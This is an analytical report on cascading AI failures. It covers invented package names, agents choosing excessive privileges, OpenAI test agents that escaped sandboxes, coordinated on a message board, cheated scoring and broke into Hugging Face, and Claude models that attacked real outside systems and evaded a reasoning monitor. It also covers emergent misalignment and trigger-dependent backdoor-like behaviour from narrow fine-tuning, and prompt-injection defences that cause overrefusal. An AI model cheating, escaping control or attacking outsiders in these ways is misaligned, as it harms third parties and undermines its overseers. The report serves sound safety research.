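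Attackers seem to have made little use of this so far. Of the 2,282 false names in Churilov's data, 25 were registered within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers sometimes register such names to protect people. If the models invent about 4.5% of the packages they mention, and one false name in 2,282 leads to known malware, then about two mentions in 100,000 would lead to malware. This assumes that every false name comes up equally often, but attackers would choose the common ones, so the true figure could be higher.

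The invented package name and the breach are distinct failures. Most invented names never lead to a breach, and people also install malicious packages because of typing errors. The invention makes a breach more likely, so this is a cascade. It starts with an ordinary factual error rather than a safety failure, because recommending a package that does not exist harms nobody by itself, so the breach should not count as one caused by a safety failure.

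A programmer might still notice the error before installing anything, but agents can remove that check. Aikido, a security company, describes a case from January 2026 involving "react-codeshift", a nonexistent package whose name blends those of two real ones. The name first appeared in a batch of 47 LLM-written skills, which are instructions that agents load for particular kinds of work. It spread, and agents tried to run the package. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the name before an attacker could.

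### More authority than the task requires

An agent can also choose a more powerful tool than it needs. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports that agents keep to least privilege on fewer than 15% of requests, and argues that software outside the model must therefore enforce the limits. The figure comes from an experiment in *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), and its meaning is narrower than it seems.

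Li and colleagues wrote requests about email, online shopping and computer files. For each area they created 20 skills and about 60 tools, and ranked them on five levels of authority, from viewing information to administrative control. The models could not see the ranks. Many requests had both a narrow solution and a broad one, and the broad one was usually easier. For instance, a model had to supply a folder's name to search only that folder, but could search the whole account without it.

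The experiment had two tasks. In one, ten models read short descriptions of the skills and picked one for each of 600 requests. In the other, the researchers gave the models a suitable skill with its full instructions, including its limits, and had them pick tools for 1,543 different requests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, picking exactly the right skill for 54.8% of requests and exactly the right tools for 26.1%. The "under 15%" figure comes from multiplying these two rates, which gives 14.3%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest product, 6.4%.

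The 14.3% figure is an estimate, because no model attempted both tasks on the same request. The true figure for Opus could be as high as 26.1% if the requests that were easy in one task were also easy in the other, so 14.3% is not strictly the "optimistic upper bound" that Li and colleagues call it. The estimate also counts choosing too little authority as a failure, which Opus did for about 10% of requests in the skill task and 27% in the tool task. If only overreaching and doing nothing count as failures, the same multiplication gives 34%. Overreaching is itself a broad category in the tool task, because it includes adding an unnecessary tool that can only view things.

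The models still overreached often. In the tool task, where they had the limits in writing, they overreached or did nothing on 45% to 67% of requests. In the skill task, the failure rate was 3% to 17% when the request made the necessary authority fairly clear, but 75% to 87% when it suggested a wider scope than the job needed. The researchers had not told the models to prefer the least powerful option, so these results show default behaviour, which explicit instructions might improve. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiments, a reminder about approval sharply reduced unauthorised messages.

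The experiment contains no cascade, because the models only named skills and tools and nobody's data was at stake. Using a broad tool that the operator has allowed is not a security failure, although it can make a later one worse. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant for one patient's latest letter, and it loads the records of the whole ward. If one of those records contains a hidden instruction, the attacker can reach all of them, just as EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's input. The model's habits therefore affect the system's security, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often they lead to a breach. If the operator had forbidden the assistant to open the other records, opening them would already be a security failure, and there would be only one failure.

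### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

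The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve secret data called a flag. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness does not give access to the flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated in its own sandbox. But they all installed packages through the same internal repository, Artifactory, which was not designed to keep its users apart. Agents could use it to see traces of one another's activity, leave messages and reach the internet.

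OpenAI had some warning. On 26 June agents found a way to gain administrator access to Artifactory, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, worked on the weakness that had given the agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory again. The main message board began when an agent with an impossible task asked the others for help.

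Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. On 9 July they took over a computing environment rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which gave them easier access to the internet. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would reveal how the scoring worked.

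On 11 July the agents used malicious datasets to read files on Hugging Face's servers, then ran their own code there and reached private records. About 1,200 agents used the board during the period METR studied, and about 700 took part in the attack. Most stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR concluded that they joined anyway because they expected the attack to help with the cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. They may also have taken posts on the board as instructions, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents. If they did take the posts as instructions, the board had much the same effect as a prompt injection,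 since the agents followed text from a source that had no authority over them.

These findings warrant caution because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was misleading. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour, so the report explains what the agents did and why, but not whether better isolation or better training would have been the more effective remedy.

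This case contains two distinct failures. The agents first broke OpenAI's control over its own test by communicating and reaching the internet, and they later broke into Hugging Face. The first failure could have happened without the second, since agents used the main board for more than a day before any of them had Hugging Face credentials. But the first failure also made the second much more likely. About 20% of the active agents took part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, and more than 90% took part after the news spread on the board.

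The intrusion was both a safety failure of OpenAI's system, because it harmed an outside organisation, and a security failure of Hugging Face's system, because intruders got in. The agents were already trying to cheat before this, which was misalignment but had not yet harmed anyone. The misalignment therefore came first, followed by a security failure at OpenAI and then harm to Hugging Face.

### Four incidents with Claude models

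Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was the company's first account of similar intrusions by its own models. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much fuller assessment. The same outside partner had built all the tests. In each test, the model was told to find a flag belonging to a fictional target and that there was no internet access. A configuration mistake had left internet access open, and none of the instructions listed which systems were in scope.

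The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Within the exercise, the model found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. It also found a document saying that a fictional employee regularly installed a certain package, whose name nobody had registered on PyPI. This created the same vulnerability as an invented package name, and the model exploited it by publishing a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. Fifteen outside machines installed it in the hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these machines leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

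In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It once noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but in the next step it concluded that the internet was probably fake. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps. Tools for examining the model's internal state found weak signs of doubts it had not written down.

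In another incident, the test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours. The model searched for it, reached the internet, ran checks and wrongly concluded it was inside a complete replica. It then broke into unrelated organisations' systems, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in four runs of one test. It found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise. In the run Anthropic examined most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

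The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the test did not work because of another configuration mistake. The model tried to end the test seven more times during the run, but it also searched for other routes to the flag, broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

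To find out what had influenced the models, Anthropic edited what they had seen in the recorded runs and restarted them from points in those runs. The table shows how often each model then stopped or left the real target alone. The replays covered different situations and lengths of time, so the figures can be compared only within each model.

| Model | Change to the recorded run | Replays in which it held back |
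|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's limits, three turns earlier | 40% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same reminder, immediately before | 90% |
| Internal research model | None | 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was real | 33% |
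| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 100% |

The results suggest that the models had different problems. Opus 4.7 needed to be told that it lacked permission, and more proof that the company was real made almost no difference. Mythos 5 followed a reminder of its limits right after reading it, but often carried on if it had taken a few more steps first. The research model probably stopped by chance, because it rarely stopped when Anthropic replayed the same moment.

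In all four incidents, a human mistake had first left a connection open. Such mistakes did not usually lead to an intrusion. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It knows of only seven runs with intrusions, and a much wider later search found no other cases as serious. The Mythos 5 incident also contains the clearest cascade that began with a model's own misconduct. The model published a malicious package, and a scanner that installed it leaked its own credentials. These were separate failures, because the scanners' job was to install suspicious packages and only one of the fifteen machines is known to have leaked anything.

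### Failed isolation or failed alignment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It withdrew that judgement in September because it had relied too heavily on the models' own explanations. It instead blamed recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but the new conclusion is more credible because it reflects worse on them than the old one did. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

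Both explanations can be true, because an intrusion of this kind requires an open path (O) and a model that takes it (T):

P(intrusion) = P(O) × P(T|O)

Eliminating either factor prevents the intrusion, so it is more useful to ask which one developers can reliably reduce than which one was the real cause.

The case for concentrating on isolation is that engineers can close a network connection and check that it is closed, whereas they can only sample a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still far from safe. The tests had also put the models in an unusual position, with orders to attack something, false information about their surroundings and sometimes no way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and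 allowed it to abandon the task, it did so every time, soon after its target disappeared. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it ships with its products, one set of which would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

But isolation cannot protect outside systems when an agent's job requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. Tighter permissions might have helped, but someone has to decide in advance what to forbid, and Opus 4.7's mistake over a company's name shows how easily a test's designers can overlook a company that the model should leave alone.

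The isolation explanation fits OpenAI's case less well than Anthropic's incidents, because in OpenAI's case the two factors were not independent. In Anthropic's incidents the path was open before the models did anything, whereas OpenAI's agents helped to open theirs by searching Artifactory for ways to cheat and turning it into a means of communication. METR reports that the agents regained administrator access to Artifactory towards the end of the study period, after OpenAI had tried to fix the earlier weakness. An engineer who estimated P(O) only from the rate of accidental misconfigurations would therefore underestimate the risk from a model that looks for gaps.

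A model's faulty reasoning can also weaken the controls meant to catch it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated.

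## How retraining a model for one purpose changes its other risks

Developers can improve isolation without changing the model. They can also retrain the model, for example to refuse more harmful requests or ignore injected instructions, but this often changes other behaviour unintentionally. These side effects are a form of coupling rather than a cascade, because they can occur without any failure.

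### Why one change affects several behaviours

An LLM's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a computer combines with the input text to predict what comes next. The model uses largely the same weights for a poem, a medical question and a line of code. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples. After each batch of examples, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the desired answers more likely, and this shift can also change how the model behaves on other tasks.

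A short calculation shows what can happen. Let R_t be the risk that developers want to reduce and R_j some other risk. The gradient of a risk, written ∇R, is a list showing how fast the risk rises as each weight increases. If training takes a small step of size η against the gradient of R_t, the other risk changes by approximately

ΔR_j ≈ −η (∇R_t · ∇R_j)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. Both risks fall when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, but reducing one raises the other when they point in broadly opposite directions. For example, a model with only two weights might have gradients of (3, 1) for the target risk and (−2, 1) for the other. With a step size of 0.1, training changes the weights by −0.3 and −0.1, so the target risk falls by 1.0 and the other rises by 0.5. Developers who measure only the target risk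 will see an improvement and miss the increase in the other.

In a model with billions of weights, the gradients for two unrelated behaviours would usually be almost perpendicular, so training one behaviour would have almost no effect on the other. A large side effect therefore suggests that the two behaviours depend on some of the same parts of the model.

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for those parts among the model's neurons, the small units that respond to patterns in the text. They chose seven cases in which a defence had shifted another risk, and in each found between 30 and 185 neurons whose activity pushed the two risks in opposite directions. In the five cases where the other risk had risen, resetting these neurons to their original activity reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the rise. These tests measured risk crudely, by the probability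 of a single word such as "Yes" or "Sure".

A second experiment measured behaviour more directly. A privacy defence had raised the rate at which one model failed to refuse harmful requests from 37.1% to 50.2%. When Meng and colleagues repeated the training with the weights of 83 shared neurons frozen, the rate rose only to 41.9%. Freezing these neurons removed most of the side effect, which suggests that they explain much of it in this case.

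Retraining can also cause side effects when a model learns the wrong rule from good examples, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. Suppose every injected instruction in the training data comes at the end of a document. The rule "ignore the last instruction" then fits the examples just as well as "ignore instructions in documents", so the model may learn either.

Engineers knew about side effects of this kind before LLMs became common. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2024) reviews them, mainly for classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). Adversarial training, for example, teaches a classifier to withstand inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool it, but also helps an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from patients with one illness,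 the attacker then learns that person's diagnosis.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that overfitting and memorisation explain these interactions. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. They measure how far a model has memorised a record by comparing its chance of classifying that record correctly with and without the record in the training data. If the chance is 90% with it and 30% without it, the memorisation score is 0.6. A defence that increases memorisation makes training records easier for an attacker to identify, while one that adds noise during training makes this harder by limiting each record's influence. The researchers used this idea to predict two untested interactions and then confirmed both. But memorisation does not explain why a model trained on bad code would start advising people to hire a hitman.

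### Broad misalignment from insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security weakness and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. But it also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time when asked eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The fine-tuned model suggested a hitman to someone tired of their husband, and said that AI should enslave humans. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

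Betley and colleagues used two controls to narrow down the cause. A copy of the model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself. Another copy was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a security class, and it did not become broadly misaligned either. They conclude that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than its content. An assistant that supplies a requested example for a lesson is not acting maliciously, unlike one that hides a weakness in a customer's program.

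The effect also differs from a jailbreak. The researchers compared their insecure-code model with models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The jailbroken models complied with harmful requests but gave few misaligned answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model usually refused openly harmful requests but volunteered harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for any. A company that checked only whether its retrained model still refused dangerous requests could therefore miss the change.

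Other researchers produced misalignment rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports instead of insecure code. One team found a "toxic persona" feature inside an affected model, a pattern of internal activity that training on insecure code had strengthened and that also appeared in answers to unrelated questions. This fits the idea that different kinds of bad behaviour depend on some of the same parts of the model. Models that had never had alignment training also became misaligned, so the effect cannot be only a by-product of that training.

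The 20% figure is weak evidence of how often a real product would harm someone. The researchers selected the eight questions, used GPT-4o to grade the answers and discarded incoherent ones. They also acknowledge that their tests may not predict practical harm. But because the experiment had controls, it does establish that a narrow change in training can cause a broad change in behaviour.

Training a model on insecure code is not automatically a security failure. A company that does this by mistake has a misaligned model but has suffered no break-in, and a safety failure occurs only when the model harms someone. If an unauthorised person corrupts the training data, that is a security failure because it violates the data's integrity. The corrupted data could then cause a safety failure months later, which would be a cascade. The two failures would still be distinct, since corrupted data may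 have no effect and a model can become misaligned without an attacker.

Such an attack might be hard to notice. The corrupted examples could all be code, while the harm appeared in advice about medicine or marriage. A company that screened its data for violent or hateful text would find nothing wrong.

Two findings seemed reassuring until April 2026. An attacker would not normally control the whole training set, and in one study that Betley and colleagues cite, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. Further training on a small number of harmless examples also greatly reduced the misalignment.

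### Repairs that work only in some contexts

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated these repairs and asked the models the usual questions, both in their ordinary form and in a new form that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, they requested the answer as a piece of text inside a Python program, even when the question was about boredom or dinner guests.

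| Attempted repair | Model | Misaligned answers to the usual questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples make up 80% of the data | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Harmless examples make up 80% of the data | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 harmless examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Users ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
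| Users ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.3% |

Mixing in harmless data made the models look safe, but some misalignment remained under the coding cue. This happened even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, far below the earlier threshold of 75%. Cues unrelated to programming can also trigger misalignment. The researchers trained another model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

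Training on harmless examples afterwards worked much better. The remaining rate was 0.41%, or about one answer in 240, and the model gave those answers only when the cue was present. The repair did not fail, although a company with millions of users might still worry about that rate.

The teaching examples retest the control in the original study. GPT-4o still passed or nearly passed, but GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question came with a note about preparing class materials. Apparent intention therefore still matters, but an innocent reason for bad behaviour does not always prevent a model from learning that behaviour. GPT-4.1 seems partly to have learned to behave badly when someone mentions teaching.

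Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its own models. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples to explain the bad behaviour, hoping that the model will not display it without the instruction. In one experiment, the examples gave a model personal preferences that matched Adolf Hitler's. Models trained on them without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in a certain format, while seven of ten inoculated models did so in at most 1%. But when the researchers restored the training instruction, which asked the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, the rate rose to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some models.

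The method worked better when models were trained on their own answers instead of another model's. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original training instruction, down from 21.6%, and gave none under harmless instructions that resembled it. Training on a model's own answers is closer to how large companies train their models, so the worst results may overstate the problem in commercial products.

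The leftover behaviour resembles a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants and later sets off with a trigger. An attacker who had corrupted the data would know the trigger, but the developer's testers would have to guess it. The same weakness can arise without an attacker if a large training set happens to include a few bad examples.

### Side effects of safety, fairness and privacy defences

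Developers rarely train a model on insecure code deliberately, but they often train one to be safer, fairer or more private. Meng and colleagues measured how often these defences change other risks, using a procedure they call CrossRiskEval. They examined 32 defended models with between 1 billion and 13 billion weights. They made 18 by applying six defences to three base models, and the creators of various defences had publicly released the other 14.

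The study measured nine risks in each model, three each for safety, fairness and privacy. The safety risks were producing toxic text, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The fairness tests covered whether the model recognised stereotypes, agreed with them and answered loaded questions. The privacy tests covered its judgement about sharing information, its willingness to answer requests for private details, and whether email addresses it had memorised in training could be extracted.

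They express each side effect as a relative change rate (RCR):

RCR = (average risk after − average risk before) / (average risk before) × 100%

If the risk before the defence is below 0.001, the formula divides by 0.001 instead, to avoid dividing by zero. In the privacy defence described earlier, the model's average failure to refuse harmful requests, measured over five runs each time, rose from 0.3712 to 0.5020, so the RCR is 0.1308 / 0.3712, or 35.2%. A statistically significant rise in a risk that the defence did not target is a conflict, a significant fall is a synergy, and any other result is inconclusive.

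Relative changes can make small risks look large, since a rise from 1% to 3% is an RCR of 200%. Meng and colleagues therefore left out 26 comparisons in which the risk started at 5% or less and changed by less than five percentage points. Of the remaining 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) were significant.

| Defended models | Conflicts | Synergies |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled tests, safety defences | 9 | 17 |
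| Controlled tests, fairness defences | 22 | 8 |
| Controlled tests, privacy defences | 11 | 12 |
| Publicly released models | 41 | 8 |
| Total | 83 | 45 |

Chance cannot explain these results, because if no defence had any side effect, only about eight of the 166 comparisons would look significant at the 5% level the researchers used. But the five runs differed only in the random sampling used to generate answers. They show that a particular defended model differs from its base model, but not that repeating the training would produce the same side effect. Some significant changes are also tiny, such as the synergy in which a model's rate of failing to recognise stereotypes fell by 1.86%.

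The safety defences produced more synergies than conflicts, perhaps because several of the tests give better scores for refusing. A model that refuses more requests will also refuse more questions about private details or ethnic stereotypes, so it will score better on privacy and fairness without having learned anything about either.

Most of the nine risks concern safety as defined here, but extracting memorised email addresses is a security risk because it breaches confidentiality. The best evidence on coupling between safety and security therefore comes from comparisons in which a safety or fairness defence changed this leakage, or a privacy defence changed the model's compliance with harmful requests. The table gives the RCR for each in the controlled tests.

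| Defence | Purpose | Risk measured | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Safety | Leaked addresses | −21.2% | −12.7% | −29.1% |
| Safe Unlearning | Safety | Leaked addresses | +13.0% | +3.8% | +0.1% |
| Unbias | Fairness | Leaked addresses | +15.2% | −9.3% | +21.7% |
| Task Vector | Fairness | Leaked addresses | +12.4% | −0.6% | +19.5% |
| NPO | Privacy | Compliance with harmful requests | +35.2% | −12.4% | −15.5% |
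| RMU | Privacy | Compliance with harmful requests | −8.4% | +0.5% | +1.0% |

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It reduced leakage in all three models, while Safe Unlearning, which has the same purpose, increased it in two. NPO made one model much more compliant with harmful requests and the other two less compliant. Developers therefore have to measure side effects in the model they intend to release, because a defence's purpose and its results on other models don't reliably predict them.

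Testing a retrained model only with direct requests for private information can also miss a loss of privacy. After Safe Unlearning, the smallest Llama model became 31.4% less likely to answer such requests, but it leaked 13.0% more email addresses when the researchers tried to extract them. In a publicly released version of Mistral with the same defence, the direct-request test showed no change, but leakage rose by 60.1%.

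Any retraining might change a model's other risks. To test this, Meng and colleagues took four cases in which a defence had raised another risk and retrained the same base models on school mathematics problems instead. The risk fell in two cases. In the other two it rose by 10.1% and 19.9%, compared with 35.7% and 56.3% after the defences. About a third of the increase in those two cases might therefore have come from the mere act of retraining. Four selected cases are too few to tell whether this is true of the others.

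The publicly released models had about five conflicts for every synergy, a much worse ratio than in the controlled tests. The reason is unclear because the released models differ from the controlled ones in age, size and training. The researchers also kept a controlled model only if its defence worked about as well as its inventors had reported.

These results show that side effects are common in small models that answer questions. They do not cover the large commercial models that most people use, and Meng and colleagues did not test prompt injection or agents.

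### What defence training does to agents

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, March 2026) argues that training models to ignore injected instructions makes them much worse agents and does not make them secure. Li and Zhao tested two well-known public defences, StruQ and SecAlign, and a later version called Meta SecAlign.

StruQ separates the user's instructions from outside data with special markers and trains the model to obey only the instructions. SecAlign does the same with DPO. Each training example contains a request, x, with an injected instruction in its data. The better answer, y_w, carries out the user's request, and the worse one, y_l, follows the injection. Training minimises

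L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to give the better answer and less likely to give the worse one. The formula does not specify what makes an answer better, so the model has to learn that from the examples and may learn a shortcut instead.

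Li and Zhao gave each model 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, and allowed up to ten steps per task. The tasks contained no real attacks, but the researchers added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results. In a separate test, they gave the models 289 attack prompts and 61 harmless prompts that contained security terms.

| Model | Defence | Usable first action | Ran out of steps | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
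|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 13.4% | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 19.6% | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 36.1% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | Not reported | Not reported | 79.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 14.4% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 49.5% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 85.6% | 18.0% | 54.5% |
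| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 99.0% | 6.6% | 36.1% |

According to the paper's summary, defended models ran out of steps on 99% of tasks, compared with 13% for undefended ones, but the 99% is for defended Mistral and the 13% is for undefended Llama. Relative to each base model, SecAlign raised the rate from 49.5% to 99.0% for Mistral and from 13.4% to 36.1% for Llama. StruQ changed Llama's rate by only 6.2 percentage points. These are still serious losses, but the summary's comparison makes the typical effect look far larger than it was.

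The failures at the first step are the most persuasive evidence that the defences damage agents, because the agent has read only its standing instructions and the user's request, so the added phrases cannot have confused it. SecAlign models refused to act on nearly half the tasks. One model with file tools replied that it could not access files. StruQ models mostly produced commands that the surrounding software could not use. The researchers removed StruQ's markers and inspected the failed commands, and confirmed that the markers were not the main reason.

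Li and Zhao argue that these early failures trap an agent in a loop of repeated attempts. This fits Mistral with SecAlign, which finished just one task, but not Llama with StruQ. Llama with StruQ failed at the first step on 77.3% of tasks but ran out of steps on only 19.6%, so it still finished at least 57.7% of tasks after failing at first.

However, the completion rates may include tasks that agents finished with a wrong result. Li and Zhao define completion as finishing with the correct result, but in every row of their results, the completed tasks and those that ran out of steps add up to 100%. Under that definition, no agent ever finished with a wrong answer, which is hard to believe. Llama with StruQ finished 41.2% of tasks within two steps but produced a usable first action on only 22.7%, so on at least 18.5% of tasks it must have declared itself finished without having successfully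 used a tool. The true loss of competence may therefore be larger than the completion rates suggest.

The results on attacks are weaker evidence. Li and Zhao chose 160 of the 289 attack prompts because undefended models had refused them and defended models had not, and the other 129 because they had got past several defences. A comparison on these prompts was bound to make the defences look bad. The researchers say they designed the set to show what kinds of failure occur, not how well a defence works overall. Results on this set cannot support their broader claim that defence training makes models less secure.

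Many of these attacks also differ from the ones the defences address. In one example, a user claims to be running a test and asks the agent to delete somebody's account. The undefended Llama refuses, but the StruQ version deletes the account. This attack is closer to a jailbreak than to an indirect injection, because the request comes from the user, whom StruQ trains the model to obey. Because the attacks were selected, they show only that training against injections can weaken a model's other refusals. The same result in a fair sample would be a clear case of harmful coupling.

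Meta SecAlign did much better. Its model finished 85.6% of tasks, compared with 86.6% for the undefended Llama 3, a difference of one task in 97. Meta SecAlign's model was trained from Llama 3.1 rather than Llama 3, so even this small difference may have nothing to do with the defence. The result contradicts the paper's general conclusion that defence training destroys agents' competence, since one of the three defences tested left it almost intact.

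### How SecAlign's creators explain the damage

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had already found signs of shortcuts by putting two harmless exam questions into a single prompt. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the undefended model. The defended model seems to have learned to treat whatever comes later in a prompt as suspicious. Adding a single word that often appears in attacks also raised the rate of false refusals by up to 50%.

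The original evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign found almost no loss of usefulness. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that these evaluations compared each model's answers with those of an older model with a very different design. Two models can beat that older model equally often even if one has become worse at particular tasks. Comparing written answers also reveals little about whether a model can still use tools.

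In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) accept much of the criticism in *The Autonomy Tax*, though they do not respond to it directly. All four researchers had helped create SecAlign. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they report that SecAlign cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. This is a much larger drop than Li and Zhao found for the smaller Llama, and this test counted a task as completed only if the agent achieved the user's goal.

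They traced the damage to the training examples. SecAlign had always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, wherever it came from. An agent's input usually ends with the user's request, after the standing instructions, so the model ignored the request and wrote nothing.

Chen and colleagues put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and used the original model's own answers as training examples, where SecAlign had used answers from an outdated model. With both changes, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 84.5% of tasks. With either change alone, it succeeded on 15.5%. Using answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, gave 57.7%, so the examples had to be not only good but also similar to what the model would have written anyway, perhaps because training then had less to change apart from the response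 to injections.

The undefended model, which succeeded on only 59.8% of tasks, often failed to produce a working command or repeated the same ones. The new training happened to reduce both problems, for reasons that Chen and colleagues could not determine, so the rise to 84.5% does not show that the defence generally improves agents. Three other models are a better guide, and their success rates fell slightly, from 43.3% to 42.3% for Qwen3 4B, from 89.7% to 87.6% for Qwen3.6 27B and from 56.7% to 54.6% for Llama 4 Scout. With 97 tasks, each of these losses is one or two tasks. The success rate of attacks on the same benchmark fell in every case, from 26.7% to 2.2% for Qwen3.6 27B.

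The severe losses therefore came from flaws in particular training sets, and defence training can avoid them. Such training may still reduce competence somewhat, and its protection is incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that a strong attack designed for the model still succeeded 47.1% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B. Critics who consider training the wrong kind of tool for controlling agents can cite that figure, but the loss of competence in the older defences no longer supports their view much.

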